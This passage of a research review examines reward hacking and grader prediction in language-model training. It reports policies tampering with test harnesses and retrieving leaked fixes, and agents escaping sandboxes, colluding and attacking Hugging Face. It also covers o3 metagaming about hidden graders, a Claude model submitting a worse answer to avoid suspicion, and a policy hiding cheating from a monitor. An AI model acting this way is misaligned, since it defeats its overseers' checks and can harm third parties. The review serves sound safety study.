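The logarithmic reward could explain why so rare a check is enough. Suppose a trick raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.99 on ordinary problems, which adds about 0.1 to the reward. If a judge with the answer key gives the same wrong solution a probability of one in a million, the reward is −13.8. Checking 1% of problems this way lowers the average reward by about 0.14 per problem, more than the trick adds. With a reward of 0 or 1, the same check would remove only 1% of the trick's gain.

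### Requiring every grader to agree

Requiring judges to agree is much harder to exploit than averaging them when one judge is stricter than the others. Gupta and Joshi list how often four judges accept meaningless symbols and openers: 80.6% of the time for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Picking one of the four at random would reward such an answer 42% of the time. If all four had to accept it, the rate would be at most 6%, however similar their errors are.

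That bound covers only a fixed list of tricks, and a policy in training can look for new ones. When researchers searched the judges' likely outputs for words that would fool the judges, they pushed the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Gupta and Joshi treat this result as an upper bound on what a policy would find.

The closest training result comes from *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents and also uses its grader as a training reward. On search tasks, the policy learned to put increasingly complex code in its messages, which caused the judge model to wrongly accept them. The developers added a second check on message style, which stopped the exploit in later runs. The check worked because it measured something the first one didn't, and code pasted into a message is bad style on any task. *Gaia2* doesn't compare requiring graders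 to agree with averaging the same graders' scores, so the advantage of requiring agreement in training remains mostly theoretical.

Requiring graders to agree can also increase how much a policy gains by predicting them. If each grader enforces its own unstated convention, the advantage of guessing well compounds, as it does on a task with several gaps in its specification.

### Qwen's interactive judge: variety or better measurement?

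The Qwen Team compared judges as rewards for a policy that writes web pages. The static judges score a page from its source code and fixed screenshots. In the interactive judge, a planner first reads the page's structure and the rubric, then lists actions such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries out the actions, and a judge model scores the page from its source code and frames from the recording.

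Policies trained with the static judges wrote longer and longer styling code and JavaScript, which raised their scores without improving the pages. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The interactive judge varies its actions from page to page, but it also collects better evidence, and either difference could explain the result.

The Qwen Team attributes the result to the evidence, since the reward depends on what the page does when someone uses it. That seems right, because a broken button fails whether or not the policy could predict the click, and unpredictable clicks don't specifically discourage padding. However, the judge still reads the source code and could in principle score longer code higher.

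The team's noise measurements support the same conclusion. The team scored the same recordings of 300 tasks five times and converted the results to ratings. The standard deviation of these ratings was 8.5 points for Claude Opus 4.7's pages and 11.4 for a Qwen3.7-Max checkpoint's pages. When new actions were planned and run before each scoring, the standard deviations were 5.0 and 10.4, so new plans added no visible variation beyond the judge's own. But these figures combine many tasks and could hide large differences on individual pages.

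Variety might matter more later in training, when a policy could learn which buttons the judge usually presses and make only those work. To separate the two explanations, one could train two copies of the policy, planning the judge's actions once per task and reusing them for the first copy, and planning them anew for every rollout of the second. If both copies kept their code short, better measurement would be enough to explain the result.

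Better measurement also made a large difference in *OPD Before RL* (2026), without randomisation. During training, answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric while leaving out the derivation it asked for. A judge instructed to watch for this shortcut and quote supporting text gave the same answers an average score of 0.42, down from 0.83.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges greatly reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. When the rubric omitted important failures, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training.

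### Noise, rejected solutions and extra computation

Random grading errors shrink the difference in average reward between correct and wrong solutions. If ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate and ρ⁻ the false-negative rate, Gupta and Joshi give the remaining difference as

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

For the three graders in the theoretical example, with independent errors of 10% each way, J is 0.80 for one grader drawn at random, 0.94 for a majority vote and 0.73 when all three must agree. Requiring agreement gives the weakest signal because it rejects many correct solutions. It may still be worthwhile, since false negatives may do less harm than false positives. In one coding experiment with J held at 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards.

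Some policies still learn well when the rewards are very noisy. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards on 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards on 30% were reversed, so a level of randomness that one model tolerates may cause another to collapse.

Trainers can limit the damage by grading all rollouts of a task the same way. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Yang and colleagues use the same criteria for all 16 answers to a prompt and redraw them only at the next step. If each answer had its own criteria, one could score higher just because its criteria were easier. Picking a new judge prompt for every call, as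 AgentTune does, carries this risk whenever the judge scores answers separately.

The extra computation varies widely. Dropping criteria adds none, because a single judge call already grades the whole rubric. A stronger judge can be expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost Yang and colleagues 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so they used it only for periodic checks. The Qwen Team's planner writes all its browser actions in one pass because an agent that decides each click separately would cost too much and accumulate errors.

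A panel runs several models on every rollout. *JudgePanel* (2026) tries to avoid this by training one compact judge to imitate a panel's deliberation. For reward models, *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that use less compute by putting several scoring heads on one shared network. But members that share most of their network are also likely to share errors, so this design may lose some of the independence that makes an ensemble useful.

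## Developers' and evaluators' reports on sealed environments

Most of the experiments so far used small models, planted loopholes or tasks outside coding. Developers who train coding models for release have to deal with accidental leaks, and a few have closed the leaks they knew about and published what their policies did afterward.

*The Verification Horizon* gives the most detailed figures. Before training, the Qwen Team deleted all commits later than the original pull request from each repository's history, and switched off the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated reviewer checked a Qwen-Turbo policy's rollouts on the training tasks for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Overall, 59.99% of rollouts passed.

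| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Pass rate | Difference from 59.99%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
| Patching with the evaluator in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Tampering with the evaluation harness | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Looking up a fix outside the repository | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
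| Retrieving solution artefacts, such as the original patch | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |

The Qwen Team concludes that cleaning the environment reduced the advantage of exploiting the leaks built into it, but that searching for the answer outside the environment still gave an advantage. The table has no figures from uncleaned environments, so it doesn't show how much of this is due to the cleaning.

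### Why a low pass rate can hide a reward

The differences in the table are correlations across tasks that vary widely in difficulty. A policy may tamper mostly when it is stuck, which happens mostly on tasks it would have failed anyway.

Suppose tampering raises the chance of passing by 10 points on every task, from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 20% to 30% on hard ones. The policy tampers in 5% of its rollouts on easy tasks and 25% on hard ones, and the two kinds of task are equally common. Then 40% of the tampering rollouts pass, compared with about 54% of the others. Tampering appears to lower the pass rate even though it raises it on every task. Training compares rollouts on the same task, so it would reinforce the tampering. Checking whether cleaning removed the reward for tampering therefore requires comparing rollouts with and without it on the same task.

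A behaviour can lower the pass rate and still appear in many rewarded rollouts. About 15.5% of all rollouts overfitted to visible tests but passed, roughly a quarter of all passing rollouts.

If policies mostly look for leaked solutions when they are stuck, the 12.35 points for solution artefacts are an underestimate. They could also be an overestimate, because fixes are easier to find for popular projects, which the model may already know well from its earlier training.

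In more than a fifth of rollouts, the policy still searched the repository's history after cleaning had removed the later commits, including the fix. Some of these searches were probably ordinary debugging.

Patching with the evaluator in mind is the category closest to predicting the grader. It was associated with a slightly lower pass rate, so there is no direct evidence here that predicting the grader helps, but differences in difficulty could be hiding a benefit.

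### What the behaviour monitor changed

The Qwen Team argues that preparing the environment can't fully prevent a policy from seeking out solutions, because the policy chooses where to look for information. The team therefore pairs its tests with a behaviour monitor, which penalises the tokens involved when a rollout matches a high-risk pattern. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer reads a sample of rollouts to find new patterns, giving priority to those that passed the tests or set off the monitor.

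The team then compared policies trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The last column below is the sum of the flagged and unflagged passes.

| Benchmark | Flagged passes, without → with monitor | Unflagged passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
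| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

Flagged passes almost disappeared, but the total pass rate fell by only about 8 points. The policy had therefore taken most of the shortcuts on tasks it could solve, or learn to solve, without them. Some of the rise in unflagged passes also comes from how passes are classified, because a pass is flagged whenever the policy looks up the original pull request, even if it would have solved the task anyway.

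The ordinary pass rate was a poor indicator of the problem because, late in the run without a monitor, it could stay high while unflagged passes dropped sharply.

The Qwen Team calls passes "clean" if its monitor didn't flag them, but the same monitor supplied the penalty during training. Any shortcuts the policy learned that the monitor doesn't recognise would also count as clean. Jiang and colleagues' policy learned to evade one of their monitors in this way, by leaving telltale comments out of its cheating programs. The fall in total passes is some evidence that this didn't happen in the Qwen Team's case, because a policy that had only disguised its shortcuts would probably have kept more of its passes. Stronger evidence would come from having a reviewer with no role in training read a sample of the clean passes.

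### Cleaning up until an attacker finds nothing

*MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes the same problem in training two much larger models. In repository-repair tasks, the policies kept finding published fixes. In a task from the testing library pytest, the policy installed a newer release and read its source code. In one from the web framework Django, it read the change history of the original bug ticket. OpenAI concedes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, discussed below, that developers can want a model to find shortcuts, which makes the boundary difficult to draw in training.

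Preparing the tasks caused some of Xiaomi's leaks. Building a project with the reference fix applied can leave compiled files, logs and caches that contain parts of the solution. Xiaomi deletes these, including caches outside the repository, but has to keep the third-party packages that the policy needs to rebuild the project offline. It also cuts the repository's history at the task's starting commit, isolates the container from the network and tells the policy not to retrieve existing solutions.

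Xiaomi then had a separate "hack agent" attack the prepared environments, guided by known exploits from early experiments. The agent found many exploits that the team had not seen in training and that the team's cleanup did not cover. The team blocked these and ran the agent again, which found more. The team repeated this process until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

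This test is much more demanding than checking a list of known leaks, but it only rules out leaks that particular agent could find. A policy that improves during training may find more, so Xiaomi kept auditing rollouts throughout the run. For most coding tasks, a grader model also compares the rollouts in a group. If it finds evidence that one relied on a leaked or external answer, it resets that rollout's reward to zero before the trainer calculates the update.

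Resetting the reward for copied solutions to zero makes training discourage them and reinforce honest passes more strongly. Suppose 8 of a task's 16 rollouts pass, and 2 of those 8 copied a leaked fix. Without the reset, the average reward is 0.5, and training reinforces all 8 equally because each is 0.5 above average. With the reset, the average falls to 0.375, which puts the copied solutions 0.375 below average and the honest passes 0.625 above. A confirmed hack still receives the same reward as an honest failure, just as it does when a hidden test catches it.

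Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of trajectories throughout training for both models. Each training step used about 25,000 rollouts, so if the percentage refers to all of them, there could have been several hundred confirmed hacks per step. Hacks that the grader missed kept their reward and aren't included in the percentage.

Before reinforcement learning began, the team also tried to make the policy less inclined to cheat. It took cases of cheating from early experiments, had the model identify what was wrong with its reasoning and continue honestly, and trained on the corrected responses. Xiaomi reports that this improved the model's alignment, but the hacking rate during the main run reflects all of these measures together.

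### Code that tries to satisfy any test

Xiaomi's audits also found behaviour that looks more like guessing what the tests check than stealing answers. Under pressure to raise the pass rate, policies trained without the comparative grader increasingly added speculative compatibility branches, exported more of their code than necessary, suppressed errors and relaxed validation. *MiMo-V2.6* describes these as workarounds that make passing more likely but may go beyond the task and make the code harder to maintain.

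If a policy has no information about whether a test will call an option `timeout` or `time_limit`, it can write a program that accepts both. This requires no leak, and the program may work perfectly well. The policy is still rewarded for predicting the tests, but it covers several possibilities instead of picking the likeliest. Hiding the tests strengthens the incentive to do this.

Policies trained with the comparative grader tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request. Among passing solutions, this grader gives more reward to those that make only necessary changes and have no side effects, so it can discourage hedging that passes the tests. A policy can also learn what such a grader rewards, but those criteria are closer to what a maintainer wants than an arbitrary option name is.

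Xiaomi also tries to reduce the need to guess by revising or removing tests that enforce requirements missing from the task description. To find these tests, it has an agent attempt each task four times and an auditing agent compare its own judgement of each solution with the test result. When the auditor considers a solution that failed the tests correct, the team checks whether the tests were too strict.

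For its cybersecurity tasks, Xiaomi went further and based both the task description and the grader's check on an existing crash report. The policy has to produce an input that triggers a particular bug. The report gives the type of bug and the place where the program crashes, and the grader accepts an input only if both match. The task description states both, so the policy has the grader's exact criteria but still has to trigger the bug. This is close to copy C in the missing training comparison, where the task states every behaviour that the tests check.

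### Isolation that wasn't there

Cursor tested finished models on SWE-bench Pro and found that sealing the repository history and restricting internet access lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.8 from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of its own Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The drops give a rough idea of how much these channels can raise scores, but some of the lost passes may have been legitimate, because restricting the internet can also cut off documentation.

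These drops are much larger than the roughly 4-point drop that the Qwen Team's monitor caused on the same benchmark. This may be because Qwen-Turbo had learned to work without the shortcuts during training, while Cursor took them away from models that relied on them. But the models and set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison.

Restrictions like these help only if they are in force. In four incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security evaluations by an outside partner. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was discovered only when staff were gathering material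 for an outside investigation. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from reinforcement learning, and found no further cases of similar severity.

Claude was looking for a secret string in these evaluations, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether models look for graders. They are more relevant to how far a developer can rely on a sandbox it believes to be closed. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read models' reasoning, missed the most serious incident because the model had argued so persuasively that its surroundings were simulated. A monitor that checks commands and network traffic, as the Qwen Team's does, is probably harder to mislead this way.

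According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. As part of the same response, the company renewed its effort to repair or remove environments that reward misaligned behaviour. In its assessment of the incidents, Anthropic repeats a warning from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance, and adds that secure infrastructure can only be one of several layers of defence.

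### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

The Qwen and Xiaomi policies mostly wanted the answer. In two evaluations of OpenAI models, agents also went after the grader.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It defines cheating as any attempt to score higher by exploiting bugs in the environment or breaking the task's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model used intermediate submissions to try to learn about the hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

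The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Every attempt METR had on several of the long tasks involved cheating, so excluding the cheating left no data for those tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what the model can do. A trainer faces the same choice each time a rollout passes by cheating, but the trainer's decision also affects what the policy learns.

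GPT-5.6 Sol still tried to find the tests when they were hidden. METR tested only the finished model, so we can't tell from its evaluation whether the model learned to do this from training with hidden tests. METR also notes that its prompts and the wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggests OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if a future model appeared much better behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

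### A search for a check that didn't exist

The second evaluation led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, communicated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

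OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study the agents' transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13 and about 700 joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents most often said they wanted to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share.

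Within four hours, the agents had a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and its public code, and concluded that the scorer would also check whether an agent had exploited the intended flaw. They warned the others on the message board that having the flag was not enough. Agents then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information about the scorer for the others.

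OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, and the agents' extra work didn't raise their scores. OpenAI calls the episode a failed metagame. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how training or evaluation works in order to get more reward.

The agents therefore gained nothing by studying the scorer, but they studied it anyway because they believed it would help. Removing the reward for reasoning about a grader changes a policy's behaviour only through training, or if the policy knows that the reward is gone. Here, secrecy kept the agents from finding out that they were wrong, and the public code gave them a detailed but inaccurate idea of the grader.

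If OpenAI had told the agents that the flag alone would count, many might have submitted it and stopped. That would have removed their main reason for attacking Hugging Face, but it would also have given full marks for cheating. If the scorer had checked how they got the flag, cheating would have earned nothing, though agents might still have tried to fool the check. Neither change would have helped an agent whose task had no legitimate solution.

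The evidence about motives is limited because it comes from what agents wrote in their reasoning and because OpenAI confined the investigation to one week. The 700 agents also read each other's messages, so they aren't 700 independent cases of a model deciding to study its grader.

### Where the habit may have come from

Most of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These made up 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Wu and Tang's small models also turned to cheating when honest solutions earned too little reward. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

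OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. It reviewed an earlier training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. Some of this earned reward, so training updates reinforced it.

OpenAI gives two examples. In the first, an agent had to recreate a software library and could compare its outputs with those of a hidden reference program. The agent gained access to the program itself, copied it into its submission and received a positive reward. Hiding the program was meant to make the task a fair test, but any agent that gained access to it would have a complete answer.

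In the second, the task was faulty. An agent had to set a particular update time for a post on a website, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent explored its environment, gained more control of the machine than it was supposed to have, and changed the time. It earned a reward for this too. The exploit didn't involve a grader, but the agent learned that probing its environment can earn a reward when a task seems impossible.

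OpenAI has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but says that some still get through. Unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors make it hard to guarantee that every one of its many tasks has a legitimate solution. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has identified its reinforcement-learning environments as a source of the problem.

OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effects of hidden graders, broken tasks and successful exploits. The rise in probing fits the idea that training taught agents to look for evaluation code, but there was no control run on repaired tasks. It is also unclear how often the agents were probing to learn about scoring and how often they were looking for tools or answers.

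After the incident, OpenAI began moving model-written code into more isolated sandboxes. It also required monitoring the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation that involves tool use. It says its current monitors would have triggered an alert more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face, but it had not been running them on these evaluations.

Instructions may matter almost as much as isolation. In a new test based on ExploitGym, agents became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI used the prompt and surrounding software from its released products. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. With ordinary hidden tests, an agent given an impossible task earns nothing for reporting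 the problem but can still pass by cheating.

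## What models reason about when they cannot see the grader

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days preparing for a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't make. A few months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had described similar reasoning in an older model, o3, and tracked how that reasoning grew during training. They call it metagaming, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's narrative. The word comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it.

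Metagaming is defined broadly. It includes obeying an instruction because a monitor might record a violation, whether or not there is a monitor, and whether the model thinks it is in training, in a test or working for a user. It doesn't include thinking about the score if the scenario itself supplies all the available information about scoring. A policy is therefore metagaming when it speculates about hidden tests, but not when it discusses tests its task told it to run.

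### More reasoning about graders, little successful cheating

OpenAI studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities and came before any safety training. A monitor read the model's written reasoning from several points in training and flagged metagaming. The share of flagged samples rose on both alignment evaluations and OpenAI's internal capabilities evaluations, which are sets of hard engineering tasks. A narrower behaviour, saying that the task looked like an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on the alignment evaluations but stayed at zero on the capabilities evaluations, so suspicion about alignment tests doesn't explain the rise in metagaming on the engineering tasks.

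The Impossible Coding Task, one of the alignment evaluations, gives an agent a bug report it can't resolve and tests whether it will submit a change that falsely claims to resolve it. Late in this training, 62.1% of samples contained metagaming. One of these samples includes reasoning about whether "there could be hidden tests not visible that might verify other aspects" and whether such tests would catch the method the model used to get around the requirements.

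In that transcript, the model reasons about getting away with something, but similar reasoning also appears during honest work. One of the researchers later said that ordinary requests such as "fix the bugs in this codebase" also led to a lot of speculation about what the graders and hidden tests would check and how the grader was probably implemented. There was almost none on very simple Python exercises or on open-ended research questions in a chat. These are informal observations without published rates.

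They are consistent with the advantage p − 1/m that a policy gets from guessing an unstated convention. A short exercise usually states everything its tests check, while a bug report for a large code base leaves much more unstated. But the bugs are also harder to fix, so the model may think about the grader mainly when it is stuck.

The same researcher suggests imagining a model that has seen only tasks scored by their outcome, and asking when thinking about the feedback would have been useful. One group of evaluations gives the model explicit permission to do things that look risky, such as changing security settings. In about 99 of 100 variants, the model hardly thinks about oversight and simply follows its instructions. The exception is a request for a convincing phishing email for a training course. Following that instruction might be wrong, and the model reasons at length about what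 the real test could be.

While metagaming was rising during training, OpenAI observed a very low rate of successful reward hacking across all training environments, so successful cheating probably didn't supply most of the reinforcement for this reasoning. The reasoning could instead have been rewarded because it helped models guess correctly what was wanted when they were doing underspecified tasks honestly, or it may just have appeared in rollouts that succeeded for other reasons.

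Still, the low rate doesn't rule out a contribution from exploits. It covers only the hacks that OpenAI detected, and Qwen3-4B needed very few lucky successes to learn its loophole. OpenAI also gives no breakdown by how completely each training task stated its requirements, which would be needed to test the benefit of prediction directly.

### More than longer reasoning or a stock phrase

Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, though a model that writes more will mention graders more often. In Log Falsification, where the model is under pressure to submit false readings, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

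Another evaluation shows that the reasoning depends on incentives. OpenAI told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Over training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to score badly on purpose. If the model had merely learned to repeat a phrase, that phrase should have become more common in both versions.

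The model also increasingly searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. When OpenAI later tested whether it could tell real transcripts from evaluation transcripts, it had not become significantly better at this. It had probably become more inclined to think about how it was being evaluated, but no better at working it out.

Some of the reasoning is hard to find because the model developed its own vocabulary. It increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whoever or whatever was scoring it. It also used "Redwood", as in Redwood Research, for many things related to evaluation, deception or alignment. A search for "grader" or "test" would have missed part of the increase, and the researchers had to read many transcripts to identify the model's terms.

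### After safety training

The released version of o3 had also gone through safety training. OpenAI compared it with the late checkpoint and got very different results from one evaluation to the next:

| Evaluation | Samples with metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Scoring badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
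| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Safety training barely changed the coding figure. This is expected if reasoning about the grader also helps models pass safety training. A model can pass it by revising its idea of what the grader rewards, without becoming more inclined to do what the developer wants. OpenAI also found that reasoning about the reward process increased when it gave models more capabilities training after safety training, though it didn't investigate this in depth.

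Log Falsification may have fallen because the model stopped falsifying logs for the right reasons, or because it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. It is also wary of training directly against reasoning about oversight, because a model could learn to hide it, much as Jiang and colleagues' policy learned to leave out incriminating comments.

Metagaming seems to be rare in everyday use. In a recent sample of traffic, manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agents and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The two figures come from different models and aren't comparable. Both count only reasoning that the model wrote down and a filter caught.

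### Grader awareness that never reaches the text

Anthropic has looked for unwritten reasoning by examining models' internal states. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, Claude Opus 4.8 began reasoning relatively early in training about how its outputs would be graded. Anthropic considers this a sign that the model may favour appearing to succeed over actually succeeding. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, the model's internal states showed awareness of being graded even though neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading.

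This 5% can't be compared with o3's 62.1%, because Anthropic sampled ordinary training episodes and counted only unspoken awareness, while OpenAI counted written reasoning on a task designed to tempt the model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that monitors of written reasoning miss anything the model doesn't write down. It also notes that the evaluators in Anthropic's assessment come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may only reflect a shared assumption.

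Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5 go further because they include an intervention. Anthropic read the model's internal states with tools that translate them into ordinary language, and checked the results with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those states. Unspoken awareness of graders was common in some training environments, especially coding environments with a high risk of exploitation. This awareness usually seemed to be only a passive belief that someone would grade the work, but in some cases the model appeared to deliberately try to satisfy the grader it assumed was there.

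Anthropic then constructed a direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to grader awareness and pushed the states away from it while the model worked. The model showed less of three behaviours that Anthropic believes its graders encourage, and this change lowered its reward in the same environments. Grader awareness therefore affected what the model did.

However, the effects were mostly superficial habits of style and presentation, and the lost reward was the part linked to those habits. This is closer to predicting a judge's taste than to exploiting a test suite. Altering a model's internal states can also worsen its general performance, so some of the lost reward may be unrelated to graders. In another experiment, Anthropic made the training environments look more like real use. Some of the coding behaviours changed significantly, although grader awareness fell only modestly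 at most, so awareness isn't their only cause.

Speculation about a hidden check can affect the work a model submits. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds figures from internal use rather than training. Monitoring found occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. The figures suggest that shortcuts are rare outside graded settings, but they don't show whether the model was thinking about a grader when it took them.

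### An odd number and a stray hint

A model's written reasoning can be so long and contradictory that it supports several explanations of the model's behavior. The o3 researchers therefore built a toy environment with only one decision. The user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even numbers. In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint notices the conflict, reasons that it should satisfy the grader and returns 4.

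The researchers varied the wording, the name of the reward field and how hard the hint was to read. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It even worked out a hint written in a notoriously hard-to-read esoteric programming language. It still used the hint some of the time when the researchers told it, in increasingly firm terms, that nobody wanted it to.

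Warning the model that people would review its reasoning whenever it exploited the hint had only a limited effect. The model still exploited the hint sometimes, and in some samples it decided the warning was a bluff because nobody would really review such a large dataset.

This environment is good for watching a preference change during training, but it represents a hidden grader poorly because it displays the grader's rule. A model might also suspect that someone had planted such an obvious hint. In similar tests, one model said it would side with users because graders would reward that, and GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. A model that cares about the grader can pass this kind of test by correctly guessing its purpose.

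### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing what the model believes before the test begins. It uses synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers written as though a claim were true. The claim then works like background knowledge, so the prompt doesn't have to mention it.

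For a choice between two ways of building a list in Python, a one-line comprehension or an explicit loop, the procedure is:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's code grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, and another in which users prefer loops. They also write the reverse of each.
2. A language model extracts separate facts from each description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens.
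3. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. Another copy trains on documents with these preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one uses comprehensions.

If f is the use of comprehensions, G is the grader and D is the party with the opposite preference, the measure is

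grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and G doesn't.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both users and the grader would have a gap of about zero. The paper mostly reports gaps in log-odds, which can reveal a change even when a style is already very common or very rare.

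The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, not how AI models behave, so the model has no example to copy. They also need to include an opposing preference, because a model told only that the grader likes comprehensions might assume that users like them too. A model made a similar inference in a trial where each document set covered only one party. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it read that EU law favoured comprehensions, it concluded that the leadership must support EU law and started using comprehensions.

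Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attributed this to weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

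### What o3 did when the grader's wishes changed

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, making 36 fine-tuned copies of each. They tested three harmless style choices, including single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. They used every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

On average, the models sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so this wasn't just a growing tendency to obey whoever the documents mentioned. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and an evaluation about keeping promises, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma.

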